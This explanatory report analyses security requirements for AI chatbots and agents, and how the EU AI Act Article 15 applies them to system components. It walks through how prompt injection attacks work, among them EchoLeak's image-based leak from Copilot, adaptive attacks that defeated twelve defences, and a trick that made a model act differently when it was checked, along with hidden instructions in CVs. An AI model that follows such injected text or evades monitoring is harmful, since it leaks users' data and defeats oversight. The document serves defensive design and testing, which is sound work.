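The log should record the account, score and filter version for every block, and alert staff when one account has many. This is difficult where customers don't allow the provider to keep their conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a product for such customers that looks for misuse spread over many requests while the data stay in the customer's own cloud.

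Repairing a learned filter takes longer than repairing ordinary software. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government restricted exports of the model because Amazon researchers had found a way around its filters. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a retrained filter was ready by 30 June and blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it flags harmless programming work more often. By contrast, OpenAI fixed two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent within one business day, according to Burges Salmon. A requirement should therefore set two deadlines, perhaps one day for a crude temporary block and three weeks for a retrained filter. The deadlines could also depend on severity, which Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks measures by how much an attack adds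 to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find.

A new chatbot model requires new tests even if the filters stay the same. A probe reads the internal calculations of one model, so it has to be retrained for the next. A filter that reads only text may need changes too, because a more capable model might lose less of its ability when it disguises an answer.

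### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training adds no computation per answer and covers every subject, whereas a filter covers only those in its constitution. A trained model can also help with the harmless part of a request and decline the rest. Anyone who obtains a copy of the model can run it without the filters, but would need to take further steps to remove the training.

The 86 per cent success rate against Claude without filters overstates the weakness of refusal training. Sharma and colleagues had removed every prompt that failed on a model without refusal training, and many of the remaining prompts used tricks already known to work. The figure doesn't measure how often the model refuses a plain request for a weapon.

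The better argument for filters is that developers can repair them without retraining the model. When Sharma and colleagues trained a model on successful attacks, the refusals it learned did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to program code. Retraining can also change the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, so developers need to test it broadly after every repair. Waiting for more capable models is unlikely to help, since Davies found that capability explains only about 10 per cent of the differences in models' resistance to jailbreaks. It makes sense to rely on training for most harmful requests and to add filters for the few subjects where one successful attack could be catastrophic.

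In a newer method, the chatbot's own model assesses each conversation after answering. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 flags 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94 per cent of the most urgent ones. The method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) objects that a prompt that has just fooled the model may also distort its assessment, while a separate filter is at least isolated from that influence. The method's false-positive rate of 1 per cent is acceptable for choosing which conversations staff should review but would be far too high for blocking answers.

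## An assistant that uses tools and reads untrusted text

Prompt injection can make an assistant that handles email forward a contract or pay a false bill, and the filters around a chatbot do little to prevent it. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists the failure to separate the two as one of six basic design failures that make such assistants vulnerable.

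### The parts of an agent

Engineers call an assistant of this kind an agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A program first joins the developer's instructions, notes from earlier sessions, a list of tools and the user's request into one text. The model answers with a tool call, such as a search of the inbox. The program runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a step limit.

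An agent therefore has seven parts:

- The *model* chooses the next step.
- The *instructions* are the developer's standing text about the agent's role and rules.
- The *memory* holds notes that the agent keeps from one session to the next.
- The *tools* are programs that search, send, pay or delete.
- The *permissions* determine which tools may run, on whose data and for whom.
- The *program that runs the loop*, often called the harness or runtime, assembles the text and executes the tool calls.
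- The *outside content* is everything that other people wrote, such as emails, web pages and shared files.

Instructions are easy to confuse with permissions. The model may ignore an instruction in its text, such as "Never send files to strangers". The rule becomes a permission only when program code refuses the call. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) describes an attack in which someone chats harmlessly for so long that the safety rules drop out of the limited text the model can read at once. A permission would still apply after this attack because it does not depend on what the model can read.

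The program that runs the loop should have its own entry too. In *SafeHarness*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite tests in which the same model's performance varied up to sixfold depending on the program around it. Every tool result also passes through this program, so it is a natural place for checks.

### EchoLeak, from the inbox to the attacker's server

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from outside an organization could make Copilot leak confidential data. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, and did not have to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public sources.

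| Step | Part that could have stopped it | Reported repair |
|---|---|---|
| An email with instructions for Copilot, worded like a request to a colleague, gets past the injection detector | The filter for outside content | Removal of certain links and images from incoming external mail |
| Copilot retrieves the email together with internal files | Permissions that keep external mail out of answers about internal matters | An option to exclude external messages in some situations |
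| The model follows the instructions and writes confidential data into a web address in its answer | The model, or an output filter that recognises every way of writing a link | None |
| The chat window loads an image from that address and so transmits the data | A chat window that loads no outside images | None |
| The browser blocks unknown sites but allows a Microsoft Teams service, which fetches the attacker's address | A narrower list of allowed services, or a Teams service that refuses unknown addresses | None |
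| The answer does not mention the email, as the attacker requested | A program that lists all sources itself | None |

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published it, and knew of no real attack. The table's list of repairs is probably incomplete because Microsoft disclosed little. Reddy and Gujral do not report whether Microsoft also closed the route through Teams.

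The model appears in only one of the six rows. An output filter removed links written in the usual notation but missed those written in a second one. The image and the Teams service are old web security problems, which engineers can solve without knowing anything about language models.

Reddy and Gujral also judge which measures would have stopped the leak. According to their table, marking external text as untrusted would not have prevented it, but strictly limiting what the browser may load would have. They ran no experiments, and their judgements are not entirely consistent. The table lists using only internal sources by default as a failure, but they write elsewhere in the paper that EchoLeak would be impossible if Copilot never used mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. The second claim seems right, since the model cannot follow instructions in an email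 it never receives.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, and the US vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. That attack hid the data in a link that the user had to click. EchoLeak used an image instead, so the user didn't have to click anything. In 2025, the ShadowLeak attack made ChatGPT's research agent visit the attacker's address. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, the victim's company might have found no trace of it in its own logs.

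Once the agent has read both confidential files and untrusted text, a requirement should cover every way data can leave the system, because securing one at a time leaves the others open.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Many developers first tried to make the model resist injections, or put a detector in front of it. They often tested these defences in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces for agents. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and general office work, according to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026). Each attack test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, such as making an unwanted payment. The software then checks the tool calls and the workplace's final state to see whether the attacker succeeded.

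The standard attacks in AgentDojo are fixed, so a defence can pass by resisting only those texts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences against prompt injections or jailbreaks. In the automated version, a program proposes hostile texts, scores how well each works, and uses the scores to write better ones. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

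Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against ten of the twelve defences. Two of the defences try to keep the model's attention on the user's request, one by marking off trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with fixed attacks to 96 per cent with adaptive ones. The most resistant of four separate detectors let through 71 per cent of attacks.

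MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs. It failed in 76 per cent of cases even though the attack program had no information about it. When the program had that information, it wrote injections that told the model to behave differently in the second run, and the failure rate rose to 95 per cent.

These results are for a strong attacker with a large computing budget. In the detector tests, the attack program also received each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not get. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors because they stop unsophisticated attacks. The researchers could not rely on automated attacks alone to find every weakness. On a selected set of tasks, the program succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

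As with the chatbot's filters, a low failure rate only delays an attacker who can keep trying, and sending another email takes almost no effort. A permission rule that blocks the agent from sending files outside the company will stop every attempt, as long as the code is correct and covers every way of sending files out. This is the main reason requirements have moved from the model to the software around it.

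Newer results support checking permissions outside the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compares two systems that do this. In AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against either system. Under attack, both still completed about 59 per cent of the banking tasks and 87 to 89 per cent of the office tasks. The paper also tests what happens when the attacker already controls the model. This is a sensible way to test permissions, because a cautious model could otherwise refuse an attack that the permissions would have allowed.

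AgentDojo may record an attack as failed even though the agent made the forbidden call, for example because the data the attacker wanted had not yet reached the agent. Anyone testing permissions should therefore count forbidden calls as well as completed attacks.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

In 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a design that assumes that injections will fool a model and limits what they can change. Five of its ten authors later helped to break the twelve defences, which did not include CaMeL. The basic division into two models comes from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, and TechSpot describe how CaMeL works:

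1. A *privileged model* receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. As Willison explains, it never sees the content of emails or files.
2. A *quarantined model* reads the untrusted content and returns the values that the plan asks for, such as a date or an amount. It has no tools.
3. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and labels every value with its origin and with who may receive it. A value that the plan calculates from an untrusted one is untrusted too.
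4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the rule for that tool to the labels. It then runs the call, blocks it or asks the user.

Suppose a user writes, "Pay the invoice that Hartmann sent yesterday." The privileged model might produce this plan:

```
mail = find_email(sender="Hartmann", date="yesterday")
bill = quarantined_model(mail, fields=["account", "amount"])
pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
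```

An attacker has sent an email in Hartmann's name. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, nothing happens, because the quarantined model has no tools and the plan has no step for forwarding. If it contains a false account number, the quarantined model copies the number, as it should, and the interpreter labels the number "from an external email". The payment rule accepts only account numbers from the user or the company's supplier list, so the interpreter stops and prompts the user to confirm.

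The interpreter does not detect whether the email is hostile, so it would also stop if the real Hartmann had changed banks. A better plan would take the account number from the list of suppliers and only the amount from the email. The attacker could still inflate the amount, so the payment rule also needs a limit. The security of the whole design depends on such rules, which somebody has to write for every tool.

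### CaMeL's results, costs and gaps

CaMeL completed 67 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, according to Tallam and Miller. A later paper, *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. The choice of model also matters. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the share of harmless tasks that CaMeL completed varied by more than 25 percentage points between models.

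Zero successes in 629 attempts would not be convincing on their own, because several of the twelve broken defences had also scored close to zero on fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* is more reassuring because it generates new attacks and still found single-digit success rates against CaMeL, hardly higher than with fixed attacks. CaMeL's design also gives a reason to expect this, since better wording cannot add a step to a plan that the privileged model has already written.

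The second model makes requests slower and more expensive. Tallam and Miller estimate that a request involving ten emails could take more than ten seconds, although they base this on the speed of GPT-4, an old model. A company with hundreds of tools also has to keep hundreds of rules consistent. If the assistant asks for approval frequently, users start to give it without reading the requests. Tallam and Miller suggest a light check for reading harmless data, a quick confirmation for changes to the user's own files, and the full procedure for payments and outgoing mail.

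Some tasks do not fit the design. If a user asks the agent to do whatever an email says, the privileged model cannot write a plan because the steps are in text it must not read. Behuve Research's *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* calls this a structural problem. It is hard to see how CaMeL could solve it without giving up its main protection.

CaMeL also treats the user's request as fully trusted, so it offers no protection when the user pastes a stranger's text into that request. It does not inspect the final answer either. A summary of a hostile document may tell the user to call a fake support number, and no tool rule applies if the user calls it.

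Information can also leak indirectly. If the plan fetches a harmless web page once for every unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. If an error occurs only when a secret meets a certain condition, anyone who can see whether the error occurred learns whether the condition was met. Twenty such yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a six-digit code, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

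In EchoLeak, the data leaked through Copilot's displayed answer, not through a tool call. The answer contained an image address, and the chat window sent the data out when it loaded the image. If CaMeL's quarantined model had read the hostile email and the internal files together, its summary could have contained the same address, and rules on tool calls would not have covered it. Developers would have to treat displaying an answer as an action with its own rule. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents that work together, so messages between agents also need rules.

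### Patterns that give up some flexibility

CaMeL follows a principle that *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) applies more generally: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper lists six patterns:

- *Action selector.* The model picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result.
- *Plan then execute.* The model decides on all tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. A hostile email can still change the wording of a message that the agent sends, but it cannot add a recipient to the plan.
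- *Map-reduce.* A separate model call without tools examines each document and returns a restricted answer, such as a number. In a pile of job applications, a hostile one could then falsify its own rating but not the others.
- *Dual model.* One model plans and another reads, as in Willison's proposal.
- *Code then execute.* The model writes a program that fixes the steps and the flow of data, as in CaMeL.
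- *Context minimisation.* The program deletes text that the model no longer needs, such as the user's original wording once the agent has turned it into a database query.

Each pattern rules out some tasks. An action selector suits a customer service menu but cannot research a topic on the web. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so developers should first ask how narrow the product can be.

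### Sixteen attacks on four general-purpose agents

Many users prefer the opposite. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, can use the shell, email and calendars, and can install add-ons ("skills") written by strangers. It appeared in November 2025 and had over 100 published vulnerabilities by the following spring. Pirch and colleagues tested it and three related agents. IronClaw is designed for security, Nanobot has a deliberately small code base, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the computer.

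The researchers compare an agent to an operating system. The model is like a user whom anyone might trick, and the program that runs the loop is like the kernel, the core that has to enforce the rules whatever the user does. They tried 16 attacks, each up to three times, through a malicious skill or messages from another person with access to the agent. The table shows the number of successes among the attacks that applied to each agent.

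| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox around files and settings | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
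| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

NemoClaw is the most instructive case because it runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. The sandbox stopped four of the five attacks on files and settings, and a network filter stopped one more. All five attacks on the separation of users, skills and memory still worked because they take place entirely inside the sandbox. The sandbox protects the computer from the agent, but it does not protect the agent's users from one another. All four agents let an attacker read another user's data and send messages to people who had not contacted the agent.

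A better model evidently helps an agent with weak permissions, but unevenly. In tests by Pirch and colleagues, all 16 attacks on OpenClaw succeeded with the open model Qwen 3.5, but only five did with GPT-5.5. To save money, the team did not adapt its attacks to GPT-5.5, so more than five could succeed. With IronClaw, GPT-5.5 stopped only one of the seven attacks that otherwise succeeded. These results are more mixed than the team's conclusion that the choice of model hardly matters for many of the attacks. A developer also cannot tell in advance which attacks the model will refuse.

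### Seven layers and a theorem

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) proposes seven layers where security controls can be placed: the trained model, its reasoning, memory, tools, cooperation between agents, the supply of outside software, and governance, which includes logs and audits. It also states a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack at another.

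The theorem has two premises. The alert of a control *d* must depend only on data from its own layer. The attack *a* must place its payload at a different layer and leave the data at all other layers statistically unchanged. Then

Pr(*d* alerts | attack *a*) = Pr(*d* alerts | no attack).

The proof takes one step. If the control receives the same data with and without the attack, it raises alerts equally often. This is correct but nearly repeats the second premise, so the important question is how often real attacks meet that premise.

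Memory entries, tool results and messages from other agents all end up in the text that the program sends to the model, so a filter on this text reads material from several layers at once. This casts some doubt on Chu's argument that the first premise is realistic because most controls read only one kind of data.

The second premise is harder to defend. An attack on memory does damage only if it changes what the model writes, which tool the agent calls or what leaves the network, and a control at that later point may detect it. Suppose a poisoned memory entry makes the agent contact an unknown address in 60 per cent of sessions, and a network monitor flags 90 per cent of those contacts and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of ordinary sessions. The monitor then raises an alert in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 54 per cent, of attacked sessions. The theorem does not apply, because the attack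 left a trace at another layer.

Chu acknowledges that the theorem excludes attacks whose payload spans layers and controls that read several layers. But the survey reports that dangerous attacks often cross layers, and all three of its model attack chains do. The theorem therefore leaves out many of the attacks that matter most. It holds best when a payload has just arrived and has not yet had any effect, because a monitor elsewhere then has nothing to detect.

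A control can also prevent harm without detecting anything. A chat window that never loads outside images would have blocked EchoLeak's automatic leak even if every detector had missed the email.

Lin and colleagues deliberately use traces across layers. A suspicious input triggers stricter checks on later tool calls, and a confirmed attack makes the program restore an earlier state and withdraw permissions. This design lowered the attack success rate by about 42 per cent on average compared with an unprotected agent, though many attacks still succeeded. The figure does not separate the benefit of sharing signals from the benefit of the individual checks.

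Chu's attention to time is more useful for testers than the theorem. A hostile document can plant a note in the agent's memory that takes effect weeks later, in a session where nothing else looks suspicious. A test that resets the agent after every task cannot detect such an attack. None of the benchmarks in the survey covers attacks that develop across sessions, though the survey's exact counts are uncertain because one researcher sorted all 116 papers.

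### Requirements for the parts of an agent

The limits in the table below are invented, for an office assistant that can read mail and make payments. The model's limit is loose because the permissions have to work even when the model obeys the attacker. The last row includes ordinary tasks and questions to the user, since an agent could otherwise pass by refusing everything or asking for confirmation at every step. As before, 299 sessions without a leak support a limit of 1 in 100.

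| Part | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | At most 10 in 100 injected instructions followed | Adaptive attacks by people and programs that know the defences |
| Instructions | No safety rule that exists only as text | Repetition of the permission tests after deletion of all standing instructions |
| Memory | A source label on every entry, and no entry from outside content that counts as the user's wish | A planted note in one session, and a check of the agent's actions over the next 20 |
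| Tools | A fixed list of approved versions, with checks on every argument | A malicious skill that tries to replace a trusted tool |
| Permissions | Payments only to accounts from the user or the supplier list, and no access to other users' data | A script in place of the model that requests every forbidden action |
| Program that runs the loop | Labels that survive every processing step, and logs that no tool can change | Untrusted values that pass through several calculations, and attempts to delete the log |
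| Outside content | At least 80 in 100 known injections flagged, and at most 1 in 1,000 ordinary messages | Old attacks, ordinary mail, and pictures at the size that the model receives |
| Display of answers | No automatic request to an outside address, even through the company's own services | Links and images in every notation, and a test server that records incoming requests |
| Whole agent | No leak in 299 attacked sessions, at least 90 in 100 ordinary tasks completed, and at most one question to the user per ten tasks | Complete sessions with real tools, test accounts and marked confidential files |

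## How the EU AI Act passes requirements from the system to its parts

The EU AI Act requires AI systems it classifies as high-risk to be robust. This requirement applies to the complete system and has no numerical targets, so the provider has to work out what each part must contribute. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name.

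The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. Cars and aircraft are regulated mainly under their own product laws, which are to include corresponding requirements.

### The five paragraphs of Article 15

The robustness duty is in Article 15. The final text, which appears in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, has five paragraphs.

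Paragraph 1 requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle, so one test before release is not enough.

Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, and places no duty on providers.

Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. For a CV-screening tool, one metric could be how often its shortlist agrees with that of experienced recruiters.

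Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, and they may use redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. If a system keeps learning after its release, they must also limit feedback loops. For example, if a CV tool favours graduates of one university, recruiters see and hire mostly those graduates, and retraining the tool on those hires as examples of good candidates reinforces the preference.

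Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires the system to withstand unauthorised third parties who exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning (through pre-trained components), adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Prompt injection fits the Act's description of adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake, though the list does not name it.

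*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the Act uses "robustness" for disruptions with unintended causes and "cybersecurity" for attacks, while machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both. A company that assigns paragraph 4 to its data scientists and paragraph 5 to its IT security department may therefore leave adversarial examples to staff with no experience of training models.

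The paper also identifies ambiguities that standards and Commission guidelines would ideally settle. Some are easy to see in the text. Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of robustness, but paragraph 4 requires as much resilience as possible. Read literally, the duty concerning accidents is stricter than the duty concerning attacks. "Consistently" could refer to performance over time, across groups of people or across kinds of input. SMIRK's pedestrian recognition was consistent on average but missed one construction worker far more often than anyone else.

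Two other gaps affect defences that rely on people. Paragraph 4 mentions organisational measures, but paragraph 5 describes only technical solutions, so it is unclear how much a recruiter's check counts as protection against attacks. It is also unclear who qualifies as an "unauthorised third party". A job applicant is allowed to upload a CV but not to manipulate the ranking, so hidden instructions in the file probably count as an attack. The wording less clearly covers an employee who manipulates the ranking from inside the company.

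### A duty on the system, translated by a risk assessment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, studied the cybersecurity requirement while the Act was still a draft. Its report, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), sets out four principles:

1. The Act is about AI systems. A model is an essential component of a system, but it is not an AI system on its own.
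2. Compliance requires a security risk assessment that takes account of the system's design.
3. Security needs an integrated and continuous approach that combines proven cybersecurity practice with controls specific to AI.
4. The known methods for securing AI models have limits.

Under the first principle, the legal requirement applies to the system as a whole, and the provider uses the risk assessment to set requirements for the components. The provider identifies what could go wrong for the whole system, finds the parts through which it could happen, and chooses where to place a measure. Because of the fourth principle, the measure will often be outside the model. A system with a vulnerable model can still comply if other measures reduce the risk enough.

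The report gives the example of a system that runs locally, which may need little adversarial robustness because outsiders have few ways to reach it. This makes sense if the system's inputs are also local, such as readings from a machine in a locked hall. But a CV-screening tool on an employer's own server still reads files from strangers, so the source of a system's data is a better guide to how much adversarial robustness it needs than where it runs.

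The Joint Research Centre also warns that outside measures will not always be enough. For some high-risk systems that use emerging technologies, compliance may not be feasible. The provider would then have to narrow the system's purpose or keep it off the EU market until the technology improves.

The final text names more attacks than the draft did, but the reading still fits because the duties in paragraphs 4 and 5 still apply to "high-risk AI systems". The text also still requires measures against specific attacks only "where appropriate".

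Nolte and colleagues instead read Article 15 as requiring an individual assessment of each component. This is partly compatible with the Joint Research Centre's reading, since a provider can assess every component without demanding the same resistance from each, and can hardly assess the risks of the whole system without examining its parts. The readings conflict when a model does badly in its own assessment. Under the Centre's reading, the provider may then rely on the measures around the model. That reading seems closer to the text, since paragraph 5 requires solutions to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

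### A CV-screening tool, from threat to remaining risk

An invented CV-screening tool illustrates the procedure. Applicants upload their CVs to a website. A converter extracts the text, and a bought-in language model gives each CV a score from 0 to 100. A program ranks the CVs, and recruiters read the top 50 of 1,000 and decide whom to interview. Once a year, the vendor uses the recruiters' ratings to retrain the model.

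An applicant can use white text on a white page to hide an instruction for the model to give them the highest score. If 30 applicants do this and it always works, they take 30 of the 50 places from people who were probably better qualified. The table traces this threat and four others through the system. All the figures are invented.

| Threat | Part | Measure | Test | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
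| Hidden instruction in a CV (adversarial example) | Converter | A comparison of the extracted text with the text visible on the page | 59 CVs with text hidden in new ways, none of them missed | Instructions in visible text |
| False ratings from a hijacked recruiter account (data poisoning) | Training data | A limit on each account's share of the ratings | False ratings in a copy of the data, and a comparison of the rankings | Slow manipulation through many accounts |
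| Hidden trigger in the bought-in model (model poisoning) | Model | A fixed, signed version, with written information on its origin | Known triggers, and a complete retest of each new version | Unknown triggers |
| Text that draws out another applicant's data (confidentiality attack) | Program that calls the model | One CV per call, and no model output to applicants | Fictitious CVs with marked details | Data that the model memorised in training |
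| Bad scan or unusual layout (no attacker) | Converter and staff | Manual review if the converter can read little of the text | 200 CVs in ten layouts each, with scores at most 5 points apart | Layouts that nobody thought of |

Suppose the vendor decides that at most 1 in 100 CVs with a hidden instruction may win an undeserved interview. The comparison in the converter misses 5 in 100, and recruiters overlook half of the undeserving CVs that reach them. The model may then obey 40 in 100 of the instructions it receives, because

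0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01.

Without the comparison, the model would be allowed to obey only 2 in 100. Given Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on a model trained to resist injections, the vendor seems unlikely to find a model that meets this limit. Adding the comparison loosens the requirement enough that a model might meet it.

The three failures may not be independent, since an applicant skilled enough to get past the converter probably also writes more persuasive instructions. The vendor should therefore test the whole path as well. If none of 299 attacked CVs led to an undeserved interview, that would support the limit of 1 in 100. Recruiters must take part without knowing which CVs are attacks, or they will read more carefully than usual.

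The first entry in the last column also needs more work. An applicant could write the instruction in ordinary type and disguise it as part of a reference. The comparison would not detect this, and at the permitted rates the attack would succeed 20 times in 100. The vendor can reduce this risk by having the model extract only facts, such as degrees and years of experience, and using ordinary program code to calculate the score from them. An instruction might still make the model report a false degree, but the applicant could have listed one in the CV anyway, and employers already know how to check for that.

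Nobody outside the company has to approve this reasoning in advance. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, biometric systems are currently the only ones on the Act's list of high-risk uses that may need assessment by an outside body. The vendor of a CV tool therefore chooses the limits, allocates them to the parts and judges the results itself. The written record matters because a market surveillance authority that investigates later will need to know why the vendor considered 40 in 100 acceptable.

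### Who answers for a bought-in model

The vendor in the example did not train the language model and may know little about how it was made. The vendor is still the provider of the CV tool and has to meet Article 15 for the whole product, including the model.

Under the amended text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the provider and the model's supplier must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. The same applies to suppliers of tools, services, components and processes. The amendment added AI models to the list by name and made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

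Article 25 does not specify the agreement's technical contents. For the CV tool, the vendor would want to know which adaptive attacks the supplier has tried, how often they succeeded and what the supplier knows about where the training data came from. It would also need notice before the supplier changes the model, and permission to attack the model in its own tests. Many online services prohibit such attacks in their terms of use. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, which would help small vendors with little power to negotiate with large model developers.

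CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act. For example, one developer might adapt another's model and supply it to a cloud company, which then rents it to a vendor. Each contract covers only one link in this chain, so the vendor may never learn of a weakness that the first developer knows about.

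Suppliers that release tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the written agreement. The exemption would cover an image library with a vulnerable resizing method, so the provider has to find the weakness itself. It does not cover general-purpose AI models. As worded, the Act still requires a vendor that downloads such a model free of charge to have a written agreement with its developer, which may be hard to get from someone who has published the model for anyone to use.

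An employer can also become a provider by accident. If a company buys a general office assistant and uses it to rank job applicants, the new purpose makes the system high-risk, and the company takes on all the duties of a provider. The assistant's original provider must then cooperate. Where relevant, this includes giving the company enough technical documentation to assess compliance, telling it about known limitations and failure modes, and granting targeted access for testing.

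The original provider can avoid these duties by stating clearly that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. Developers of general assistants have an obvious reason to include this statement in their terms. An employer that ignores it still has all the duties of a provider but no right to the developer's help under this paragraph. This is harsh on the employer, but making a developer support a use it had excluded would also be unfair.

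### Standards that list the controls directly

The risk assessment leaves most decisions to the provider. Other documents instead start with a list of things that every developer or operator should do.

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published the European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, in December 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, an earlier version had 13 principles, divided into 72 items that a company can track, across five phases (secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life). The standard applies to systems with deep neural networks, including generative AI. Vendors, system integrators and operators can all use it as a common baseline, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*.

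The US standards institute NIST creates control overlays by selecting controls from its general security catalogue and adapting them to one kind of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for several uses of AI, including language-model assistants, predictive models and agents. An agent that can send money would therefore get a different set of controls from a model that only forecasts demand.

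A small vendor without security specialists can work through a list, and a buyer can use one to ask two vendors the same questions and compare their answers. A list also reminds people of parts they tend to forget, such as old model versions that nobody has deleted.

But a general list cannot include the calculation for the CV tool, because the limit of 40 in 100 depends on that tool's converter and recruiters. A vendor could have an inventory of its components, a process for updates and a record of its tests, and still use a converter that lets white text through. It makes sense to treat the list as a minimum and use the risk assessment to decide what else the product needs.

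EN 304 223 also has a different legal role from the standards written for the AI Act. The Estonian standards body's entry for it (EVS, 2025) lists no EU directive or regulation that it supports. Following the standard may provide good evidence of careful work, but an authority does not have to presume that a system that follows it complies with Article 15.

### Does the model have to resist attacks?

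The Joint Research Centre's reading supports the broader argument that most applications don't need an attack-resistant model because other measures take less work. In the CV tool, comparing two versions of a text takes a few lines of ordinary code, whereas nobody has yet found a way to make the model resist every hidden instruction. Attempts to make a model more resistant can also reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs, as happened with Dong and colleagues' traffic-sign detector. A provider that accepts this loss may comply better with paragraph 5 but less well with the accuracy requirement in paragraph 1.

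The surrounding measures can fail too, as happened with the software around Anthropic's prototype filters. A software update might break the converter's comparison without anyone noticing. Undeserved interviews would then rise from 1 to 20 in 100 attacked CVs. If the model obeyed only 10 in 100 instructions instead of 40, they would rise to 5 in 100. So even a moderately resistant model limits the damage while another part is broken.

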